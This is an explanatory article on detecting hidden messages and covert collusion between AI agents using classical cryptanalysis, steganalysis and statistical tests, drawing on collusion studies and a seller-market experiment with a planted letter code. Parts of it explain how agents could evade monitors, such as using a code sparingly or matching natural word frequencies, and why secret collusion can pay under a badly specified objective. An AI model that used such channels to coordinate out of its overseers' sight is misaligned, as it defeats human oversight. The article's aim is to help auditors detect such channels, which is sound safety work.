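# Using cryptanalysis to detect hidden messages between AI instances

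## What does it mean to search AI transcripts for hidden messages?

A language model is a program that writes text by choosing one word or word fragment at a time. An AI agent is a language model with instructions, some memory and usually a few tools. Companies increasingly put several agents on one job, and the agents write to each other in ordinary language. Each running copy of a model, with its own prompt and memory, is an instance. A transcript is the log of what a group of instances wrote, along with their tool calls and timings if those were recorded. Searching a transcript for hidden messages means testing whether some of that ordinary language carries a second meaning shared by the agents but not by their overseers.

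Reading an AI transcript may not be enough to find a hidden message. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that agents can coordinate in ways that look just like harmless interaction, even to an overseer who sees every message. Two older disciplines deal with this kind of problem: cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes and ciphers, and steganalysis, the search for messages whose existence has been concealed. In their 1998 conference paper *Steganalysis*, Johnson and Jajodia distinguished detecting such a message from disabling it, for instance by removing extra spaces from a document.

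### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, set out the standard version of the problem in 1983 and published it in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells may write to each other, but the warden's trustees carry the letters and the warden reads them all. He allows the correspondence because he hopes to pass off a forged letter as genuine, and the prisoners accept being read because they need to plan an escape. The warden will stop the letters if they are in an obvious cipher, so the prisoners have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent, through what Simmons called a subliminal channel.

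According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was still classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to verify arms treaties. A sensor was supposed to report how many missiles a site held but not where they were, so each side had to work out how the other's equipment might hide forbidden data in permitted reports. Someone who runs AI agents today is in a rather similar position, reading the output of a system whose workings they only partly understand.

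The prisoner who writes is the sender, the one who reads is the receiver, and the warden is the auditor. The innocent letter is the cover text and the escape plan is the payload. A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden also interferes with them. Anderson and Petitcolas give two examples of interference. In 1586 the English secret police, who had broken the cipher of Mary Queen of Scots, forged a postscript to one of her letters asking for the names of the six men who were to kill Queen Elizabeth, and obtained the names. In the twentieth century a censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had kept everything an honest family would have cared about, so the reply showed that the exact word mattered to these correspondents.

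*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prisoners with AI agents. The agents work alongside one another, each with its own objective, while a monitor reads the channels between them. The paper also explains why such agents might hide anything. It splits an agent's objective J into a main goal g (make money, say) and side conditions h (no fraud), so that J = g + h. In an invented example, honest work earns g = 10 with no penalty, while collusion earns g = 15 but incurs a penalty of 20 if the monitor sees it. Honest work then scores 10, open collusion −5 and secret collusion 15. Training towards a badly specified objective is therefore enough to favour secret collusion, even if nobody set out to build a deceptive agent, provided that the agent can carry it out.

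The payload can also be a single fact rather than a plan. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta et al., 2026) considers an assistant that runs on someone's device, can open private health records, and hands routine tasks to an agent in the cloud. If an attacker has tampered with the assistant, it could use its ordinary task messages to tell the cloud agent whether a record contains a particular diagnosis, while still getting the task done.

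### Two sellers and an opening letter

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) provides a very small example. Three seller agents and three buyer agents trade in a simulated market for ten hours. Each lot is worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer. Once an hour a seller may post a message, which the other sellers read at the start of the next hour.

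Two of the sellers, A and B, receive a private instruction with a code and the information that their bonus depends on their combined profit. B should hold its asking price if A's message begins with S and lower it if the message begins with L. A's messages are short remarks about the market, such as "Slow trading so far" or "Little trading so far" (both invented examples). The third seller also reads these remarks but takes them for small talk.

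Denamganaï wrote eight remarks for A in advance, each in an S version and an L version with the same meaning. In a calibration run, B's model followed the letter in 35 of 36 hours, so a single letter is a workable channel for a capable model. The experiment does not show that a model would invent such a code unprompted, since the instruction gave B the code and A's remarks came from a script.

### Four things that look alike

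Suppose that an auditor reads the sellers' messages and something seems off. There are at least four explanations, and they call for different responses.

The easiest kind to spot is a cipher, a rule that makes a message unreadable without hiding that it exists. If A posted a line of random-looking characters, the auditor could not read it but would know at once that A had sent something private. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon separated ciphers from concealment methods such as invisible ink, which he left out of his theory as "primarily a psychological problem". An eavesdropper can still learn something from cipher traffic without breaking the cipher. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a British police force that found enciphering its radio was not enough, because criminals noticed the encrypted traffic nearby and reacted to it.

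Steganography hides the fact that anyone is sending a message. The S and L code is steganography because every remark would pass as ordinary. A careful sender can also encipher the message before hiding it, so that an auditor who finds the channel still cannot read the message.

Private jargon can look just as suspicious. Agents that adapt to each other over many rounds drift away from common language, which Denamganaï describes as the benign version of a secret convention. Two sellers who have settled the same point twenty times might end up writing "lot 4, usual". A newcomer wouldn't understand it, but neither seller chose it to keep anyone out, and an auditor with the earlier messages should be able to work out where it came from.

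Agents can also coordinate without communicating about it. Two sellers who share a bonus, for example, may both keep their prices high without discussing prices. Motwani and colleagues cite work by Calvano and co-authors in which agents using Q-learning, a method of learning from trial and error, came to collude without any explicit channel between them. Denamganaï's experiment includes a market of this sort, where the pair has a joint bonus and neutral messages but no code. That transcript contains no payload for a search to find. A clean audit is therefore evidence against hidden messages but doesn't rule out collusion.

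### What the auditor holds

Codebreakers classify attacks by what the attacker knows or controls. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has the intercepted messages and general knowledge, such as which language the writers use. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also knows the true content of some messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can choose the content and see what the system turns it into. An auditor of AI agents may be in any of these positions.

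| What the auditor holds | Closest attack model | What it allows in the seller market |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the messages | Ciphertext-only | Count how often A opens with S or L |
| The text, plus the agents' prompts and secrets | Known-plaintext | Line up A's openings with what A wanted B to do each hour |
| The sender's model, to run at will | Chosen-plaintext | Give A the secret "hold" a hundred times and "lower" a hundred times, then compare the openings |
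| The power to alter messages or replay a turn | Chosen-plaintext if the auditor changes A's secret; chosen-ciphertext if the auditor changes A's message | Reword A's remark and see whether B's price moves |

When agents belong to different organisations, an auditor often has only the text of their messages. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, a paper of August 2026, starts from that constraint and criticises earlier work on secret collusion for offering no monitor that works without access to the models. An auditor inside the company that runs the agents can search much more effectively, because the prompts and memories show what each agent knew when it wrote each message. The auditor can then run a known-plaintext test, which looks for features of the text that vary with a secret the auditor already knows.

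Someone with direct access to the model can also look inside it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) trains detectors on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. The paper reports that language models judging the transcripts, including strong Claude models, could not identify the runs with hidden messages unless they first saw a few examples of the code.

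Searching transcripts for hidden messages differs from codebreaking in ways that mostly make the auditor's job harder. A codebreaker with an intercepted cryptogram knows that it contains a message, while an auditor must first establish that there is one. Cryptography also has a standard assumption that the opponent knows the method and lacks only the key, the secret information that sender and receiver share. Anderson and Petitcolas trace this assumption to Kerckhoffs in 1883. The auditor of a transcript usually does not know the method, and the message could be hidden in first letters, sentence lengths, punctuation or the order of a list. Shannon answered a similar objection by treating the choice of method as part of the key and giving each candidate method a probability. This works in theory, but in practice it leaves the auditor with a long list of features to try.

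Johnson and Jajodia describe the known-cover attack, in which the steganalyst compares an original image with the altered one. This method needs adjusting for AI transcripts because a message that an agent has just composed has no original. The nearest substitute is the cover distribution, meaning the probability that the agent would have written each possible message if it were hiding nothing.

### When both agents are copies of one model

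Simmons's prisoners had to agree on their method before they were arrested, but two instances of one model may not need to agree beforehand. Motwani and colleagues divide what an agent knows into local knowledge, which is in its prompt, and global knowledge, which is in the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. Copies of one model share all their global knowledge, including any sense of which option is the natural one to pick.

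That shared sense can help players coordinate without communicating. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. If they chose at random, they would match about once in a hundred tries, but people do far better because they converge on numbers like 1, 50 and 100. Game theorists call these focal points, or Schelling points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave games of this kind to more than 20 language models in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. The models often did as well as human players or better, and models from one family coordinated better than a mixed group.

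Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that if two agents find the same question salient, they never have to discuss what the hidden message is about. Shared salience serves as a ready-made codebook, a table linking signals to meanings, so the channel has to carry only the answer. In the market, two copies might both recognize without discussion that the question is whether to hold or lower.

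This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the evidence on tacit coordination is more mixed than the headline result suggests. On one question, Aharon and colleagues offered five prizes and scored agreement on a scale where random picking gives about 1 and perfect agreement gives 5. People who were trying to coordinate scored 4.33, and nearly all of them chose money. The models scored 2.71 and tended to choose chocolate. More reasoning did not help the models coordinate, and sometimes made them worse at it. Identical copies presumably agree more often than different models do, but choosing the same item from a short list is much easier than arriving at the same code for prices, which requires both sides to choose the same feature of the text and give each of its values the same meaning.

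The auditor may have a copy of the model too. A model's developer always has one, and so does anyone who downloads a model with public weights (another word for its parameters). Shannon observed that a secrecy system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the codebreaker and the intended reader have the same information. A code that two instances derive purely from their shared parameters is such a system. An auditor can show A's message to a third instance and ask it to interpret the opening, and in principle that instance can work it out as well as B can. The auditor can also run A's model many times without the secret to estimate the cover distribution instead of guessing at it, as long as the prompt, model version and settings match.

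A copy lacks the pair's local knowledge, so a key has to come from that knowledge. It could be a private instruction, a memory file, or a string of random digits that only the pair holds. The sellers' code was of this kind. B's notes mentioned the code in all 40 of the turns that Denamganaï sampled with the code in force, so an auditor with those notes could have read it there. A copy is also a poor stand-in for an uninvolved bystander, because if the convention lies in the parameters, the copy will respond to it just as B does, and comparing the two won't reveal it.

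### Bits, entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Four measures make these ideas exact. They come largely from Shannon, and more directly from codebreaking than most accounts suggest. Diffie (2015) points out in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* that Shannon wrote a technical report on cryptography in 1945, three years before his famous paper on communication.

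A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. "Hold or lower?" is such a question if A wants each about half the time. Nine of A's messages reach B in time to matter during a ten-hour market, so the code can deliver nine bits in all, one more than a computer commonly uses to store a letter.

**Entropy** measures how uncertain an outcome is before it is observed. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. If A's instruction to B is equally likely to be "hold" or "lower", its entropy is 1 bit. If it is "hold" nine times out of ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because B could usually guess the instruction without reading the message. Cover text also has entropy, which limits how large a payload it can hide. A's script has eight remarks in two versions each. If all sixteen are equally likely, a message has an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits,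 of which 3 come from the choice of remark and 1 from the opening letter.

A hidden channel can do harm even if it carries very little information. Revealing whether a person has a certain diagnosis, for example, takes at most one bit. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described how a billing program could leak a customer's data through the exact amount of a bill, and he recommended that designers who cannot remove such a channel limit how much it can carry. Schroeder de Witt replies that a strategic sender will use whatever capacity is left to send the most damaging fact available.

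**Mutual information** is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. It equals the entropy of the second thing minus the entropy that remains once the first is known. Before seeing A's letter, an observer who expects B to hold or lower with equal probability has 1 bit of uncertainty. In the calibration run, B followed the letter 35 times out of 36. If lapses are equally likely after either letter, 0.18 bits of uncertainty remain once the letter is known, so the mutual information between the letter and B's price move is about 0.82 bits. If B ignored the letter, it would be zero.

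The measure requires both the messages and the private facts behind them, so an auditor who has only the text cannot compute it. Pandey and colleagues construct two senders that always route incident reports to the right department and attach an extra label, 0 or 1, to every message. One sender picks the label by a coin flip, and the other sets it equal to a private fact from the report that is true half the time. The label and the private fact share 0 bits of information under the first sender and 1 bit under the second. Both senders produce the same messages at the same rates, so no one can tell them apart without knowing which private fact lay behind which message.

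**KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence** measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and so how quickly samples give evidence of which one produced them. For a suspected distribution P and an honest one Q, it is Σ P log₂(P/Q), the average weight of evidence per message, in bits, when P is the true source. Suppose that honest sellers open with S or L in 20% of their messages, while a seller using the code does so every time. Each S or L is then five times likelier under the code, so the divergence is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and three such messages in a row multiply the odds of a code by 125. The divergence is different when Q is the true source. In this example it is then infinite, because an honest seller will soon open with some other letter, and that one message rules out a seller who always uses the code.

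The pair could instead use the code in only one hour out of ten, at times known only to them, and let A write naturally otherwise. A's share of S and L openings would then be 28%, compared with 20% when it always writes naturally. The divergence drops to 0.026 bits per message, so the auditor needs about 88 times as many messages for the same evidence, although the pair has cut its hidden traffic only tenfold. If A can match the natural rate exactly, the divergence in these openings is zero, and counting them will not reveal the code, however long the transcript.

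## Can counting letters, words and phrases reveal a code?

Counting how often a seller's messages open with S or L is a new use of an old method. The Arab scholar al-Kindi wrote the first known account of it in the ninth century. The method breaks simple substitution, in which the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another and always uses the same replacement. Each replacement appears as often as the original letter did, so if e is the most common letter in the original, its replacement will be the most common letter in the ciphertext.

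A popular exercise uses an enciphered passage from Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Gold-Bug". The most common letter in the ciphertext is I, the most common pair is XL and the most common triple is XLI. In English the most common are e, th and the, so the codebreaker tries I for e, X for t and L for h. The next most common letter is E, which is probably a. These guesses produce fragments like "heVe" and "atthattMZe", which look like "here" and "at that time", so V, M and Z are probably r, i and m. A wrong guess tends to produce nonsense a few words later, and the codebreaker then goes back and tries another.

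### A cipher with a repeating key

People who knew about frequency counts invented ciphers to defeat them. The best known is the Vigenère cipher, in which a keyword sets how far each letter moves along the alphabet. With the keyword LOT, the first letter moves 11 places (A to L), the second moves 14 and the third moves 19, then the pattern repeats. The letter e becomes P, S or X, depending on its position in the message.

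Here is an invented order to a seller, enciphered in this way. The groups of five are only there for legibility.

SCEOH APDKT QXFBM TZMSS ELGMS CNCHA PBEZK XCHAP DKTQX MSYZF XEVXZ HAPFL PZEPF LDSXE VXMIR PFL

A codebreaker who doesn't know the keyword can start by finding its length. Friedrich Kasiski published a method for this in 1863, although Charles Babbage seems to have found it earlier. When a common word such as "the" is encrypted twice with the same part of the keyword, the ciphertext is the same both times, and the distance between the two copies is a multiple of the keyword's length. In the example, HAP starts at positions 5, 29, 38 and 56, with gaps of 24, 9 and 18. PFL starts at 58, 64 and 76, with gaps of 6 and 12. The longest repeat, HAPDKTQX, has a gap of 33. The only number above 1 that divides all of these gaps is 3.

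The index of coincidence, which the American cryptologist William Friedman introduced in the 1920s, is the chance that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. If a text has N letters and a given letter occurs n times, the index is the sum of n(n − 1) over the letters of the alphabet, divided by N(N − 1). It is about 0.067 for English and 1/26, or about 0.0385, when all 26 letters are equally common. Simple substitution doesn't change the index, because renaming the letters doesn't affect how often they match.

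To find the keyword's length, the codebreaker writes the ciphertext out in columns and calculates the index of coincidence for each column. If the number of columns equals the keyword's length, the cipher has shifted every letter in a column by the same amount, so the column's letter frequencies should be as uneven as those of ordinary English.

| Number of columns | Index of coincidence within columns |
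|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.035 |

Three columns stand out. The figure is well above 0.067 because the message is short and happens to contain many e's (17 of its 78 letters).

Each column is now a simple problem. In the first, P occurs 7 times out of 26. If P is e, the letters have moved 11 places, and the first letter of the keyword is L. In the third column, X occurs 7 times, which suggests a move of 19 places and the letter T. H and F tie in the second column, so the codebreaker skips it and decodes the other two. The message then begins "h?ld?he?ri?e", fairly clearly "hold the price". The second ciphertext letter, C, is therefore an o, which makes the keyword LOT. The full order is "Hold the price until the last hour, then lower the price before the other sellers see the buyers."

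### Homophones flatten the counts

A clerk can also defeat counting by giving common letters several symbols each, called homophones. Suppose the clerk divides the hundred numbers from 00 to 99 among the letters by frequency, so that e gets about 13, t about 9 and z only 1. If the clerk picks freely among the numbers for each letter, every number turns up about 1% of the time, and the index of coincidence falls to about 0.01, the same as for random numbers.

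Real ciphers were seldom that thorough. A feature carried by Hiru News describes a letter from the Thirty Years' War whose writer used up to eight symbols for e. If he used all eight equally and e made up about 13% of the letters, each symbol would have been about as rare as b is in English.

Homophones hide how often each letter occurs much better than they hide which letters tend to follow each other. In English, for instance, the symbols for q are nearly always followed by one of the symbols for u. Computer programs exploit this by starting with a random key, changing one assignment at a time, and keeping the changes that make the result look more like real language. Such searches have solved the Zodiac killer's 408-symbol cipher and letters by Mary Queen of Scots.

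Bruton, Beloucif and Megyesi (2026), in *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment*, trained a neural network on pairs of ciphertexts and solutions made from English and Swedish texts of 1500 to 1899, without giving it any language statistics. It recovered nearly every letter, even in messages of 50 letters and with copying errors added. But all the ciphertexts drew on one shared pool of codes, in which a given number always stood for the same letter, and the network failed on ciphertexts from outside the pool. A detector of this kind would help an auditor who has already cracked one codebook check whether other agents are using it, but it wouldn't find a new codebook.

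### How much text a codebreaker needs

If a ciphertext is very short, several keys will turn it into sensible English, and nobody can tell which is right. The ciphertext WNAIW, produced with a five-letter Vigenère keyword, could mean RIVER or WATER. In 1949 Claude Shannon estimated how long a ciphertext must be before only one sensible reading is possible, a length he called the unicity distance.

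For simple substitution the calculation goes as follows. The alphabet has 26! possible rearrangements (26 × 25 × 24 and so on), so if all of them are equally likely, the key has an entropy of log₂(26!) = 88.4 bits. A random letter carries log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits, while a letter of English carries only about 1.5, because the surrounding letters make it fairly predictable. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter is the redundancy of English. Among all strings of L letters, then, only a fraction of about 2^(−3.2L) reads as English. A codebreaker who tries every key will find about 2^(88.4 − 3.2L) wrong ones that still produce something sensible. That number falls to one when

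L = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

With 20 letters, about 22 million wrong keys would still fit. A three-letter Vigenère keyword has only 14.1 bits of entropy, so about five letters should be enough to identify it, and the seller's order had 78. Homophones increase the number of letters needed. If each of a hundred numbers could stand for any of the 26 letters, the key would have 470 bits of entropy and the codebreaker would need about 147 letters.

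The unicity distance concerns whether a unique answer exists, not how hard it is to find. Di Santo and Lanziani (2025), in *Linguistic Predictability and Search Complexity*, tried 10,000 random keys on enciphered passages of Renaissance Italian. As the passages grew from 200 to 1,000 letters, the share of keys that scored close to the best score shrank. From 600 letters, it was generally below one in 10,000, about the smallest share a sample of that size can show. So a longer text makes the right key easier to recognise, but a codebreaker guessing at random will almost never find it.

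### Language models as codebreakers

Until recently, language models were bad at this. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) tested whether seven models could recover 501 texts disguised in nine ways. The strongest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovered 98% of the texts exactly when every letter was shifted three places, a cipher that is very common online. It recovered only 1% with a Vigenère cipher, although every text used the same keyword. This looks more like recall than analysis, but the models could write only about a thousand words, which is not much for breaking a cipher by hand.

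The wrong answers were often fluent. One model turned "Patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations" and then got the rest of the sentence right. In another benchmark from the same year, the best score across nine classical ciphers was 45%, according to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026). That survey also mentions confident decryptions that OpenAI's o1-Pro had made up. This matters for auditing because a model that can invent a plausible plaintext for a real cipher can presumably invent one for an innocent message.

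OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, still failed a fairly basic test of codebreaking. To study how models learn unfamiliar languages, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) created some in *RASHID* by putting real languages through substitution ciphers. To check that GPT-5.1 couldn't just undo the cipher, they gave it 150 inputs in five languages with step-by-step instructions for deciphering them. It consistently mistook Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French for English, and its decipherments had almost nothing in common with the originals. Bafna and colleagues allowed that a model might succeed with more text and a better set-up.

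Newer models have overtaken these results. In a June 2026 case study, Antal, Pavuk and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o to help transcribe and solve old postcards written in simple ciphers. In August, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to find and solve an unsolved cipher, and told it to avoid any that could support many plausible answers. In 44 minutes, Fable produced a solution to a 370-year-old cryptogram of 64 numbers. Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026), attributed this to models being good at tasks with "lots of searching and testing". Some of his readers doubted that the numbers were in the original 1653 book.

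A German radio message from November 1918 illustrates the searching and testing. It was encrypted with the ADFGVX cipher, which turns each letter into a pair of symbols and then shuffles the symbols. In *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, prinz (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it with a keyword that, according to the records, the Germans did not adopt until twelve days after the message. The decrypted text reported that an English cruiser had reached Sevastopol and that an Allied squadron would follow on the 26th. Astra then checked the cruiser's logs and confirmed both the arrival and the squadron.

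The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer, used the same model to break an 1809 coded letter to one of Napoleon's generals. It took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking. He worked from a single blurry scan from a 1969 journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a well-known list of unsolved historical ciphers, told reporters in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

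Models can also attack modern ciphers. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, who dismiss Vigenère as a toy cipher, gave five models the source code of 49 cryptographic schemes with known practical breaks. The models broke between 65% and 86% of them. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

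There is still reason to have an ordinary program do the counting. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS*, showed models the raw bytes of encrypted files and asked which of seven types of cipher had produced them. The models were right 30.8% of the time, against 14.3% for guessing, while a simple classifier using measured features of the files scored 69.2%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since much of the classifier's success came from file sizes and similar clues. When the models could also see descriptive details such as file names, they reached 71.7%. They seem to have been better at using those details than at noticing statistical patterns in the bytes. A sensible auditor would therefore have the model write a counting program and then look at the results.

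Most of these codebreakers could also tell when they had succeeded because the result was readable text, but an auditor of agent messages has no such signal.

### From letters to fluent messages

An agent's message is good English, so its letter frequencies will look normal. The sellers' code fixes only one letter per remark. To find it, the auditor has to count features the agent could have varied without changing the meaning, such as opening letters, synonyms like "start" and "begin", the use of a semicolon or a full stop, and the order of items in a list. Five items can go in 120 orders, so their order can carry almost seven bits.

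The auditor has to compare the messages with the cover distribution rather than the standard table of English letter frequencies, because a seller with a lot to say about slow trading will open with S fairly often for honest reasons. The auditor can estimate the cover distribution from fresh output on the same prompts. For each logged message, the auditor restores everything the agent had read up to that point, asks for perhaps 50 new messages, and counts their opening letters. Sixty logged messages would yield 3,000 fresh ones, enough to estimate a rate of 12% to within about one percentage point.

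If the agent's prompt contains the code, a fresh copy given the same prompt will use the code too, and counting will show no difference between the logged messages and the new ones. The auditor should therefore read the prompts and remove anything suspicious before generating the comparison set. This won't remove a code that is in the model's parameters. Using a different model for comparison would avoid that problem, but two models differ in many ways that have nothing to do with a code.

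### Fifteen messages that open with S

Suppose an auditor has 60 messages from one agent, and 15 of them begin with the letter S. In a very large set of fresh output from the same model on the same prompts, 12% of messages begin with S, so the auditor would expect about 7 in 60. The auditor then needs to work out how likely a count of 15 or more would be by chance.

If each message independently has a 12% chance of opening with S, the probability of 15 or more is

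p = Σ C(60, k) × 0.12^k × 0.88^(60 − k), summed from k = 15 to 60,

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of 60. This comes to about 0.004, or one in 240. Statisticians call it an exact one-sided p-value: exact because it uses no approximation, and one-sided because it counts only surpluses of S. On its face it is decent evidence that something is going on.

But the auditor probably counted all 26 letters and only then noticed that S was high. With 26 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, a transcript with no hidden message would produce at least one false positive 74% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Here that gives about 0.11, which most people would not treat as a finding.

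If one more message had opened with S, making 16, the corrected p-value would have been 0.04, below the significance threshold. The threshold therefore shouldn't be taken too seriously, and the baseline deserves at least as much attention. If the 12% baseline came from only 100 fresh messages, the uncertainty in that figure would raise the uncorrected p-value to about 0.03.

The problem gets worse as the auditor checks more features. With 1,000 features, such as synonyms, punctuation marks and list orders, 19 of 60 messages would have to open with S before the excess stood out. One solution is to find a suspicious pattern in part of the transcript and test it on fresh data. If the auditor writes down "too many openings with S" and then finds 15 such openings in the agent's next 60 messages, the p-value for the new batch is 0.004. It needs no correction because the auditor ran only one test.

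Even a very small p-value would show only that the agent's messages differ from the fresh ones. A software update or a forgotten line in the prompt could also cause that difference.

### Which codes counting catches

Counting works best on codes that repeatedly force an unusual choice. In the example of the two sellers, if honest sellers open with S or L 20% of the time, as assumed before, the chance that nine honest messages in a row would do so is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Even if the auditor checked all 325 possible pairs of letters, correcting for that raises the chance to only about one in 6,000, so a single ten-hour market is enough to expose the code.

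Codes that disturb a lopsided habit are also quick to detect. Suppose a model writes "start" 80% of the time and "begin" 20%, and an agent uses the two words to send random-looking bits, which changes the split to 50:50. The KL divergence is 0.32 bits per message, so about 31 messages would on average raise the odds of a code a thousandfold. If the auditor had to search 1,000 features, that would cancel the increase, and the auditor would need about 31 more messages to restore it.

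An agent could try to blur the counts by changing the code from message to message, say S or L in the first hour, P or T in the second, M or W in the third, then S or L again. Like the Vigenère cipher, this code is weak because its pattern repeats. An auditor who sorts the messages into three columns in rotation will find two letters dominating each column. The auditor needs about three times as many messages and has to try different numbers of columns, each of which adds to the number of tests.

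Counting fails when the code matches the agent's habits. If a model already uses "start" and "begin" equally often, encoding random bits in that choice changes neither count. Combinations of choices may still contain traces, as they do with homophones. For example, a writer who has used "start" once may tend to keep using it, while a coded message would switch between the two words more often. Counting pairs of choices could detect this, unless the sender also matches the usual frequency of each pair. Tests that use the model's own probabilities for every word can cover far more of these connections between choices than a hand-made list of features.

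Counting can also miss a code that agents rarely use, and it can't catch one they use only once. For example, if an assistant leaks one patient's diagnosis through the wording of a single message, investigators have only that message to analyze.

An auditor who finds a code may still be unable to read it. Shannon's calculation relies on the redundancy of the hidden message, and a string of "hold" and "lower" instructions may have none. If both are equally likely each hour, any sequence of them makes as much sense as any other, so the redundancy is zero and the unicity distance is infinite. The auditor could collect S and L openings for years without learning from them which letter means "hold". To learn that, they would need a fact from outside the messages, such as what A wanted from B in a particular hour.

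## What changes when the auditor knows what the hidden message might say?

In the Second World War, British aircraft sometimes dropped mines in the sea partly so that the German navy would report them in messages encrypted on the Enigma machine. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park were trying to read these messages. A warning about new mines would probably contain the word for mines and the name of the sea area, which the British had chosen. The codebreakers called a stretch of known or guessed plaintext a crib, and they called this way of producing one gardening.

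Cribs were especially useful against Enigma because the machine never turned a letter into itself. Suppose a ciphertext begins QINPVT (an invented example) and the crib is MINEN, German for mines. The crib can't start at the first letter, because the I in MINEN would line up with the I in the ciphertext. It could start at the second letter, which would mean Enigma turned M into I, I into N, N into P, E into V and N into T. Machines called bombes then searched for Enigma settings that would produce all of these pairs.

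An auditor of AI agents rarely knows the exact wording of a hidden message, but one who can read the agents' prompts and memories often knows what an agent had to hide. Online poker companies have a similar advantage over cheats because they can see every player's cards. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Pat. No. 7,604,541* describes a method that uses this knowledge to test whether players' behaviour depends on information that only one of them should have.

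### Lining up the secret with the wording

In an invented example, an agent sends 40 messages to a partner. According to its private notes, it wants the partner to hold a price in 20 of those messages and to lower it in the other 20. Honest agents in this system open with a greeting about half the time. This agent does so 21 times, so an auditor who only counts greetings will find nothing odd. The greetings do look odd when the auditor sorts the messages by what the agent wanted.

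| What the agent wanted | Greeting | No greeting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Lower | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 21 | 19 | 40 |

To find this pattern, the auditor first lists features that might carry a code, as for counting. It's best to do this before looking at the secrets, because an auditor who can keep inventing features can easily find a "code" in almost any text. The auditor then makes a table like this one for every feature and calculates the mutual information between the feature and the secret.

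Before reading a message, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the agent wants "hold" or "lower". If the message opens with a greeting, the chance of "hold" is 18 in 21, which leaves 0.59 bits. If it doesn't, the chance of "hold" is 2 in 19, which leaves 0.49 bits. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.54 bits, so checking for a greeting removes about 0.46 bits of uncertainty. A partner who read a greeting as "hold" and its absence as "lower" would be right in 35 of the 40 turns.

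The chi-square test measures how surprising the table would be if greetings had nothing to do with the secret. In that case, the auditor would expect 10.5 greetings and 9.5 messages without one in each row. Every cell is 7.5 away from its expected value. Squaring each gap, dividing it by the expected count and adding up the four results gives

χ² = 2 × 7.5²/10.5 + 2 × 7.5²/9.5 ≈ 22.6.

For a two-by-two table, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000002. If greetings were one of 1,000 features on the list, the Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value to 0.002, which is still strong evidence.

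The auditor should then check the result on fresh runs, testing only the greeting and only in the direction already found. Suppose a greeting appears in nine of ten new "hold" turns and two of ten new "lower" turns. The one-sided p-value is about 0.003, which needs no correction because this is a single test.

### How much mutual information is just noise?

An estimate of mutual information from a finite sample is almost never exactly zero. In 40 turns, a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the secret will appear to reveal about 0.018 bits on average, and the highest estimate among 1,000 such features will typically be around 0.2 bits. So the auditor can't treat every positive estimate as evidence of a leak.

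People who test computer hardware for leaks have the same problem. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) estimates by simulation how large a channel noise alone would appear to create, and compares the measured value with that estimate. For ordinary programs, *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) presents HyLeak, a tool that corrects its estimate for this bias and gives a confidence interval.

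In *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage*, Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha (2010) tested a remailer, a program that forwards emails in a shuffled order so that an onlooker can't tell who is writing to whom. They sent in three messages in each of the six possible orders and recorded the order they came out in. They found an apparent leak of up to 0.023 bits but warned against taking it as evidence of a real one. The frequencies in their table are consistent with 1,000 trials, and with that many trials noise alone would produce about 0.018 bits.

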